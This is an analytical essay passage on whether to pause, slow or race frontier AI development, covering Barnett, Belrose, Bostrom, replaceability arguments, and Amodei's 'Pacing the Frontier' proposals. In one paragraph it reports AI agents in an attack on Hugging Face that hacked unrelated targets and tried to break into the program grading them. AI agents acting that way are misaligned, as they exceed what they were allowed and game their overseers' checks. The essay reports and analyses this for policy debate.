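In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10–50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was meant to last three months but became part of a complete phase-out. A pause on AI might also last longer than intended if developers first had to prove that a model was not hiding its intentions. Barnett doubted that they could prove this within decades.

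A pause might also cause investors to withdraw. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives AI progress in the short run and would be hard to restart once it lost momentum. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of a very long stop is low. She compares people who worry about it to someone on fire who refuses to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

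People could keep postponing advanced AI even if they still intended to build it. Bostrom describes a swimmer who means to get into cold water but decides at every moment to wait a little longer. Even without such weakness of will, the people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single dominant power or an international body controlled the timing. Each generation that chose to wait may also not be making a mistake, since later ones would know more about the risk than people do now.

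### How a pause might make AI more dangerous

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in the 2023 debate that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe. She was writing about a pause at the level of GPT-4, and some of her argument is now out of date.

Belrose's first concern was alignment research, which proceeds largely by trial and error. Researchers try a method on a model, see how the model misbehaves, and adjust the method. A pause would have confined them to models that she thought already behaved quite well, so they would have learned little from their experiments. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, she wrote, researchers had no general-purpose models to study, and most of the theory they produced turned out to be useless or misleading.

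The events of 2026 partly support her argument. The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed dangers that researchers could hardly have observed in GPT-4. But the attack also makes her confidence about alignment look premature, and a pause today would leave researchers with far more capable models than the pause she had in mind. OpenAI used its own pause in September for safety work, so at least one developer thought it could put such time to use. A pause triggered by dangerous test results, which another participant in the debate preferred, would leave researchers with still stronger models.

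Belrose also feared a compute overhang, the sudden jump in capability that better chips would allow once a pause on training ended. She cited an estimate that chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. She thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from such jumps.

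Over six months, the same rate gives an improvement of only about 15%. The stock of chips could grow much faster than that if companies kept buying them. However, wolajacy expects a pause to end the investment boom, and companies would then buy far fewer chips. The more likely this AI winter is, the smaller the overhang we should expect. Governments could also restrict chip-making during the pause, or end the pause in steps by gradually raising the limit on training. Belrose doubted that they would manage this well. She was right that restricting training alone leaves a gap, because existing models improve when they have more computing power to try out and check ideas. The reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024 work this way.

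Her last main mechanism was displacement. If only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers could work for laboratories elsewhere, often remotely, and other governments could take the opportunity to invest. Illegal laboratories could rent computing power abroad. The pause would then improve safety overall only if the gains in the countries that paused outweighed the faster and more careless work elsewhere. Bellamy's estimate makes displacement more plausible than it was in 2023. If a laboratory in the Emirates is only six months behind, it could catch up during a six-month pause, whatever China did.

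A coordinated pause would prevent this if every country with a capable laboratory joined. Belrose thought that unlikely, and feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce such a pause could bring permanent tyranny. Bostrom describes the same dilemma, in which loose enforcement leaves development to the least cooperative states and tight enforcement might become totalitarian. Both dangers grow with time, however, because cheating gets easier and more states become able to do it. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, they might both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle.

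A campaign for a pause could do harm even if it never produced one. Bostrom's list includes ignored warnings that lose credibility when no disaster follows, a backlash that sidelines safety researchers, and a public dispute so bitter that no sensible policy can pass. The participant who favoured a pause triggered by tests worried that public pressure would lead companies to do safety work that looks good instead of work that helps. The loss of credibility, at least, has not been severe so far. Governments and companies ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, yet the *Pacing the Frontier* statement still had wide support inside the companies three years later.

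### What would remain if pausing were easy

Suppose every country kept its promise to pause, nobody needed intrusive surveillance to verify it, and the pause could cover chips and end gradually. The pause would then not displace development to other countries or create a case for a police state. The overhang would shrink to the progress researchers made on paper and with small models.

Even if a pause were feasible, lives would still be lost to the delay, and this would be the main reason to end it. How much those deaths matter to the decision would depend on how long the pause lasted and on whether future people count, since the same starting risk can justify a delay of months or of decades. Alignment researchers would also still lack stronger models to study, which matters more the earlier the pause begins.

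If the whole world could pause AI development without effort, the danger of never restarting could even increase, because no rival would break the pause and force others to decide whether to resume.

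## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

The people who run an AI company may believe every warning about advanced AI and still build it, because they expect their rivals to build it if they stop. This is a replaceability argument, a claim that doing something harmful makes no difference, or is justified, because someone else would do it otherwise. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

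1. Other companies or countries will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. If we abstain, either nothing changes or we hand them the lead.
3. We would build it more safely than they would, or use it better.
4. So we may build it, or even must, and quickly.

The argument moves from premises about what will happen, along with a judgment about what counts as better use, to a conclusion about what is permissible. That step requires a moral principle that people who use the argument rarely state. This principle, which we can call the no-difference principle, holds that an act is permissible if the world would be no better without it, and obligatory if the world would be worse without it. Someone who rejects it can accept all three premises and still refuse to build.

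### Companies and officials who use it

In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that people were probably bound to create it once they had invented the transistor. If one company stopped, others would build it "nearly as fast". If all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop, with so much money and military power at stake and no way to enforce a promise.

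Amodei did think a "slight moderation" was possible if democracies refused to sell chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies. That could give democracies a few years' lead, some of which they could spend building AI more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as a commitment to keep racing. He criticized Amodei for not discussing building the capacity to slow down later, and suspected that Amodei felt unable to raise it in public.

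Anthropic has stated the premise about safety more directly, in a passage quoted by the law and security site Lawfare. The company calls its work a calculated bet that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

American officials apply the same reasoning to countries. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", and that winning would help address the risks, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "China will overlap us" if the government began regulating AI, as Murphy reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had gone further on 8 September, saying "There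 is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. A week later he stated the premise about better use plainly, telling a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", according to Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

The officials do not apply the argument consistently. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reports that Johnson said on 15 September that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, but also that companies should slow down if they want to. If slowing down would lose the race, it would do so whether Congress or the companies chose it. AP reported that David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the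 company heads that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. That advice makes sense only if nobody else would soon build it instead.

Bessent also urged Congress not to give AI companies the liability exemption that he said they wanted. His reason, quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, was that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build". On that view, a company whose model caused a disaster could not defend itself by arguing that a competitor would soon have released a similar one.

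### The claim that the future is already written

The boldest version of the first premise comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. They include Matthew Barnett, who warned of a global police state in the 2023 debate. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. Any barriers people put up only delay the water from reaching the bottom.

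Their main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. In 1886, Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

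They accept that countries have held back nuclear power and human cloning. But nuclear power had cheap substitutes, and cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military gains, and they expect AI that fully replaces human workers to offer such gains. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

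Luke Drago, who runs an AI start-up, objects to both the history and the moral drawn from it. In *Technocalvinism*, he notes that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, so a society can understand a useful device and not adopt it. He also calls the thesis unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any undeveloped technology that its advantage must have been too small. This second objection is too strong, because Barnett and colleagues could name in advance which technologies offer a decisive advantage and wait to see whether anyone forgoes them. But they have not done so, and until they do, the thesis is hard to test.

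Drago objects on moral grounds that a belief in inevitability leaves people blameless for building harmful technology. Barnett and colleagues do not quite use inevitability as an excuse, since they argue separately that full automation would be good because it would bring abundance and medical cures. If they are right about that, nobody needs an excuse for hastening it, but otherwise its inevitability is a reason to prepare for it rather than to hurry.

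Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this self-defeating, since people who thought an outcome was certain would not need to recruit for it. If they answer that recruits would make it happen sooner, they concede that individual choices affect the date, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about safety.

### When replaceability excuses

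"Someone else will do it anyway" is sometimes a good excuse. If a lorry driver thinks a supermarket is ruining her town, refusing to deliver to it helps nobody, because another driver will bring the same goods an hour later. But nobody thinks a hired killer is entitled to take a job because he knows his client could hire someone else.

The driver's only reason to refuse was the effect on the town, which her refusal would not change. The killer would also be wronging his victim, which gives him a reason to refuse even if other killers are available. Building dangerous AI resembles the killer's case if exposing people to a serious risk of death without their consent wrongs them. Someone who believes this has a reason to refuse even if a rival plans to build the AI anyway.

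The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in his 1973 essay "A Critique of Utilitarianism". George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague offers him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague tells him that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if he declines, the job will go to a man without scruples who would pursue the research much more eagerly.

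A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, will tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the convictions around which he has built his life. If he must drop it whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences, their projects determine what he does, whatever his own convictions are.

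Williams thought that integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In a companion case, a captain will have twenty captives shot unless a traveller named Jim shoots one of them, in which case the other nineteen will go free. Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. If an AI company could really cut the chance of human extinction by several percentage points by building first, its position would be closer to Jim's than to George's, and few people would tell it to refuse for the sake of its integrity.

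But George's case supports AI companies less than it seems to. George would fill a vacancy, so his acceptance keeps the eager man out. A company that starts building frontier AI doesn't displace anyone, because its rivals go on building and now have one more competitor. George's acceptance also does good only because he would work slowly, which is close to the opposite of building as fast as possible.

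An engineer who applies to an existing laboratory is in a position more like George's, because someone else may well take the post. But the next candidate may be less able. Drago mentions that Meta offered one researcher $1 billion and reportedly had to add another $500 million before he accepted, and companies do not bid like that for people they can easily replace. The offer shows how much Meta valued him, but it is weaker evidence of his effect on the whole frontier, which might have advanced just as fast if he had stayed where he was.

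Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" addresses the excuses that someone else will act anyway and that one's own share is too small to matter. To test the second excuse, Glover imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. The next week they have doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm.

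AI companies sometimes argue that their share of the effect is small as if that showed they were replaceable. If ten companies each bring a dangerous system forward by eighteen days, together they bring it forward by about six months, and each can honestly say that its own effect was hard to detect. A company is replaceable only if the others would make up its full eighteen days if it dropped out.

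Glover gave more weight to consequences than Williams did, but he wanted people to count all of them, including how a refusal influences other people. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly warned that AI might kill everyone. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* recounts that several company heads called for a slowdown soon afterwards. This timing doesn't prove that he prompted their calls, and the summer's security incidents probably mattered more. But someone else taking over his research would not undo any influence his resignation had.

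### Delay and odds are differences too

Even someone who accepts the no-difference principle can use it only if abstaining makes no difference. For that to be true, someone else would have to be certain to build an equally dangerous system just as soon.

Even if someone is bound to build powerful AI, when it arrives still matters, just as murder matters although everyone dies eventually. Amodei wrote that others would build it "nearly as fast", which allows for some delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, one of the assumptions in Bostrom's model, a three-month delay lowers the risk by about half a percentage point, while at most 0.2% of the world's population would die during the delay.

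It is also hard to be certain that someone else will build an equally dangerous system. If the chance is 90%, and the system carries a 30% risk of extinction, abstaining reduces the overall risk from 30% to 27%. That three-point reduction is equivalent to saving an expected 240 million lives or so. When the harm is this large, even a small chance that no one else would build the system makes "someone else will" a much weaker excuse.

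A company that trails its rivals does not delay advanced AI by stopping, unless its decision influences them. A leader's decision matters more, partly because other companies catch up by copying the leader, which is called fast-following. Bessent told the House committee that Chinese models "distill from the US models", meaning that their developers train them on the American models' answers. If he is right, a pause in the US would also slow China, which weakens his warning about losing the race.

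A commenter named Larks raised this possibility and two others in a discussion of Sharpe (2025), *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* The other two were that if one country paused, its rival might feel less need to hurry and pause as well, or might gain a large enough lead to be more careful than either country had been before. Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, thought both of these unlikely. He saw some truth in the point about copying, but still expected the gap to close, and expected most of the slowing to come early, when it would do less good.

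Shulman worries that a unilateral pause by the United States would make the race closer. A close race leaves less time for safety work just as AI becomes most dangerous, and the leader can no longer risk pausing when a pause would matter most. On this argument, abstaining does make a difference, but a harmful one. The argument also gives the leader a reason to save its pause for later and seek an agreement in the meantime, but not to use up its lead by building as fast as it can.

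### Whether a safer builder makes the world safer

Much of Anthropic's case depends on the premise that it would build more safely than others. An example with invented numbers shows how much that premise can support. Suppose a rival's AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and ours would carry 20%. If we stay out, the rival builds first and the risk is 30%. If we enter and have a 40% chance of being first, the average risk is

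0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 30% = 26%.

Entering seems to make the world 4 points safer. But our entry may also speed up the race. Rivals may cut short their testing, investors may put more money into all the contestants, and competitors may learn from what we release. If this adds more than 4 points to the risk of whichever system comes first, our entry does net harm. In general, entering helps only if

chance of being first × safety advantage > risk added by a faster race.

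The table gives the most risk, in percentage points, that a faster race can add before entry starts to do harm.

| Chance of being first | Our AI is 2 points safer | 10 points safer | 20 points safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 12 |

A small safety advantage justifies very little acceleration, even for a company that will probably win. How much acceleration would cancel the advantage depends on how quickly safety research is reducing the risk. If research reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the 4-point gain disappears once our entry brings the first system forward by about sixteen months. If research halves the risk each year, the gain disappears after two and a half months of acceleration. A company that believes strongly in its own safety research therefore has more reason to worry about shortening the time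 available for it.

Building quickly also reduces our safety advantage. If we skip tests to keep up with the rival and our risk rises from 20% to 27%, we are only 3 points safer than the rival, and the gain from entering falls from 4 points to 1.2.

However, a careful company can do good without coming first. Amodei writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. If our example lowered the rival's risk from 30% to 27%, the average risk after we entered would be 24.2%, and our entry would do harm only if a faster race added more than 5.8 points. This counts in Anthropic's favour, though a company might also influence its rivals by publishing safety research or showing that it was willing to wait.

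The calculation is different for a company that is already in the race. Leaving would not erase what its rivals have learned from it or return the money investors have put in. Anthropic could therefore have been wrong to start building frontier models and still be right to continue. Even if it was right to start, that would not settle how fast it should go now.

Bessent's "good guys" argument raises a separate question about how people would use AI that works. Which country builds the system matters little unless the builder stays in control of it, but at a 20% risk of losing control, that is still 80% of cases. An American official can reasonably care a great deal about those cases. But haste that adds to the risk makes them less likely, so an official who wants America to win also has a reason to avoid carelessness.

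### An argument that every racer can make

Suppose four companies each believe that their own AI carries a 20% risk and everyone else's carries 30%. They cannot all be right. If every system actually carries a 25% risk, no company makes the world safer by entering. If the first company starts alone and each of the other three adds 2 percentage points by speeding up the race, the risk rises from 25% to 31%, even though each newcomer believes it is lowering the risk.

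A company's belief that it is more cautious than its rivals is therefore weak evidence that it is, particularly when its leaders stand to become very rich if the belief is true. An outside estimate of how safe each company's systems are would be better evidence. But even that would not settle who would use AI well, because American and Chinese officials could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which side is in the right.

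Chinese commentators attribute the same reasoning to Americans. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said of US companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, told the same newspaper that the United States always assumes other countries would treat it as it would treat them. A Chinese official who believed Ma would have much the same reason to press on as Bessent has, though these comments don't show what China would actually do.

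The belief that nobody will stop also makes it less likely that anyone will. If a company expects its rivals to continue, it trains its next model, and the rivals then cite that model as their reason for training another. Governments that consider a pause impossible do not fund the inspectors who would make one easier. Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, wrote in reply to Sharpe that when campaigners treat a moratorium as unrealistic, they "make that more true". Amodei warns in his January essay that belief in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling, but he does not apply that warning to his own claim that nobody can stop AI.

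However, people who hold a self-fulfilling belief can each still be right. In a bank run, depositors are right to expect the bank to fail, because the others are withdrawing their money. A single depositor who trusts the bank anyway loses her money and does not save the bank. A company that paused alone, trusting others to follow, might do no better. John Strand, who owns a computer security firm, told TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

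This reply is sound up to a point, but it defends some people better than others. A small laboratory is like the single depositor. The president of the United States is more like the bank's largest customer, who may start the run by announcing that he is withdrawing everything. When Trump says that America will not slow down, he gives Beijing strong evidence about what America will do. The heads of the leading companies influence one another in a similar way, though less strongly.

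Government deposit insurance also prevents bank runs, and it does so without requiring depositors to trust one another. A coordinated pause works similarly because a company or country that is sure its rivals will not stop can offer to join one and lose little if they refuse. If all the countries and companies able to build such a system agreed to stop, and kept to it, nobody else would be left to build it. Shulman favours agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but would not want NATO to destroy all its weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. He likewise thinks campaigners should ask for an international agreement on AI instead of a pause by America alone.

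## The case for slowing down without stopping

In January 2026 Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI companies could not slow down because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026). Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that they must slow down. He was still as worried about China, but he now thought that the dangers were growing faster than the work on safety, and that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead.

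### What changed Amodei's mind

The first of Amodei's two reasons was speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought AI's help explained much of the change, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

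The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had hacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to break into the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic and blamed them partly on poor filtering of broken training environments, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports.

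He still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and spent it on alignment.

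### Three steps and a waiting period

The September plan begins with outside evaluators working inside each frontier company, with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. According to Infobae, they would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not suppress a finding because it was unfavourable. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any later promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else, and agreed in October to let METR do the work.

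The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such agreements between competitors may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. He also wanted regulation to cover companies that would not cooperate.

In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Aditya Sinha, a public policy specialist, describes four levels of this coordination in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The level just below the pause is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared this limit to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and called it just at the edge of the possible. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown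 plan a Cold War script* that, meanwhile, he wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad.

In Part 2, published in November, Amodei turned some of this into an outline for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of new frontier models, submit them to testing and auditing, and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block the release of a dangerous model, or even its training or internal use.

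The most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. During that time, the company could not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, so its researchers would have to keep using the older one. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent each model from starting work on its successor as soon as it is finished, because people would lose the chance to understand one model before the next arrives.

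He would also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This rule, like the thresholds OpenAI proposed the same day, would amount to a conditional pause for any company whose safety and security fell short.

### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic's own 14-day wait is an experiment, and the company may lengthen it. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so the company can use a new model for those purposes immediately. It will also extend the six-week delay to its next model's pretraining if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision. The delay let the company move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put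 ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal use of one frontier model.

The company is still in the race under this approach. Amodei defends staying in as a "race to the top", by which he means that a careful company can show that responsible practices work and put pressure on its rivals to copy them. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. To create that pressure, he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

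This is a better argument than the claim that the safest company must win, since a good practice can spread whoever is ahead. But Amodei admits that the method works best for the leading company, though a footnote adds that it still works to some extent from behind, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz takes up that last concession in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That shows some willingness to make sacrifices for safety, but it doesn't show that the company slows the field more than it speeds it up.

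### How much time the measures would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the delays with a model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results for two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would match the best human AI researchers and fully automate their work. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could do nearly all white-collar work.

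| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
| 60–90 day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 3.5–5 months |
| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |

The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. The 14-day estimates assume that the wait continues throughout the period in which AI rapidly automates research. All the estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. He also thinks the model behind these estimates slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay.

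A wait delays the first milestone by about the length of the wait, and the second by nearly twice that. The longer second delay is plausible because a company loses more by using an older model when AI does more of the research. The pretraining delay achieves so little because it holds up one training run while the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

Even the longer wait falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei wants. If the delay to the second milestone kept growing in proportion to the wait, companies would have to hold back each new model for about seven months to gain a year. The power to extend the waiting period may therefore matter more than its starting length.

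### Whether pacing is too weak

Lifland supports much of Amodei's plan but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He would prefer to stop AI research and development soon and negotiate with China. If development isn't stopped, he thinks capping the computing power companies use for AI research would work better than blocking models that pass capability thresholds.

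Amodei replies that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic because the gap between American companies is usually a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. He and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead and still delay dangerous AI by only a few days. A company acting alone can sacrifice much of its lead and achieve very little, which is a good reason to want rules that bind all the companies.

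Other critics doubt that Anthropic is giving up much. A software blogger points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company saw the original training date and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The company released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and two more models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. It had disclosed the pretraining delay to investors in October as a risk to its business. The blogger accepts that the delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal penalties.

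The 14-day rule is harder to check. The same experiment might make a model both safer and more capable, and Anthropic decides whether it counts as safety or capabilities work. Embedded evaluators could help, since they could see when the company finished a model and what staff used it for. But Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect its intellectual property.

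Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection to Amodei's comparison with banking. Examiners inside a bank have an effect because the government can punish the bank severely. Sinha adds that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas Anthropic invited its own evaluators. Both criticisms were fair in September. The November proposals would partly answer them by making evaluators mandatory and letting the government block a model, but Congress would have to pass them first.

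Enforcing a speed limit on AI development also requires a way to measure its speed. Sinha observes that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The waiting period partly avoids this problem because inspectors would check dates and uses instead of a rate. They would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

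### Whether it serves the companies that are ahead

Other critics object that pacing would go too far and benefit the wrong people. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies, which cannot afford the costs that Anthropic can, and would hurt the makers of open models, which anyone can download. If the leading companies agreed to slow down together, they could also spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them.

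Sacks voiced the same suspicion in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints. He dared Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, since, he said, their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier and needed neither permission nor a suspension of antitrust law. In his view, product liability and the market already gave them good commercial reasons to make their models more predictable. If they insisted on their preferred regulations first, he would conclude that they wanted to capture the regulator.

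Altman partly agreed. He wrote the same day that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* The article also reports that OpenAI had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks. Anthropic's training delay is another response to the dare. However, a voluntary slowdown by two companies can last only until a third catches up, which would take only a few months if that is the gap between American companies.

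Amodei has also denied wanting regulation to replace liability. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. He thinks liability is not enough by itself, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence for this. As Sinha points out, the agents attacked outsiders, not OpenAI's customers, so customers would not have punished OpenAI for the harm by taking their business elsewhere. Liability could cover harm of that size, but not a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

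The charge of favouring incumbents is stronger against some of his proposals than others. Audits and risk reports cost a small company proportionally more, and a rule that models must pass a test before release could protect whoever passed first. The waiting period would mostly burden the leaders, because a company well behind the frontier has no new frontier model to hold back. An antitrust waiver most obviously risks enabling a cartel, so its wording would have to exclude discussions of prices and customers.

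METR's independence is also open to question. The American Conservative notes that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. A regulator could remove most of the doubt by choosing the evaluators itself.

Whether slowing down is wise does not depend on Amodei's motives. Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, which went on to raise $81 billion. He concludes that the public cannot rely on the industry to restrain itself. That is an argument for giving someone outside the industry control of the pace, which Amodei's own legislative proposals would partly do.

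### Whether it costs the United States its lead

Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Amodei answers that America can slow down and stay ahead if it also holds China back, chiefly by denying it chips. Sinha sees a tension in asking the country to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are consistent as long as the controls slow China more than America slows itself.

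How well this works depends on how much time Amodei wants to gain. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, a 60–90 day wait would use up two to five months of a six- to 12-month lead. A slowdown of one or two years would use up the whole lead, unless chip controls lengthened it or China slowed down too. So he probably needs the third step of his plan as well as the first two to get the safety gains he describes.

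The chip controls may make that step harder. Amodei accepts that global pacing will require China's cooperation, but the Global Times, as quoted in The Korea Times, dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. A government that sees an offer of mutual restraint as an attempt at containment has less reason to accept it.

### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Only one of them, the danger from authoritarian states, bears on whether a pause is feasible, and it does so for only one kind of pause.

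The United States could pause alone, so if Amodei is warning against a unilateral pause, he is claiming that the result would be bad rather than that the pause is infeasible. If he is warning against a pause that also bound China, his warning has force only if China would refuse or cheat. That is a feasibility objection, but it depends on a prediction he does not defend in the sentence. His January essay at least gave a reason for such a prediction, which was the lack of any way to enforce a promise. Mowshowitz takes him to mean a pause without China, and thinks America's lead is large enough to make even that less dangerous than Amodei fears.

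The second reason, AI's great benefits, is about whether stopping is desirable. Amodei gave it first when CBS asked him in September about a ban, saying that people would lose new medicines, as Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf* reports. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a one-year pause. Slowing development enough to delay the same AI by a year would also delay the same medicines by a year, and Amodei already accepts a delay of that length.

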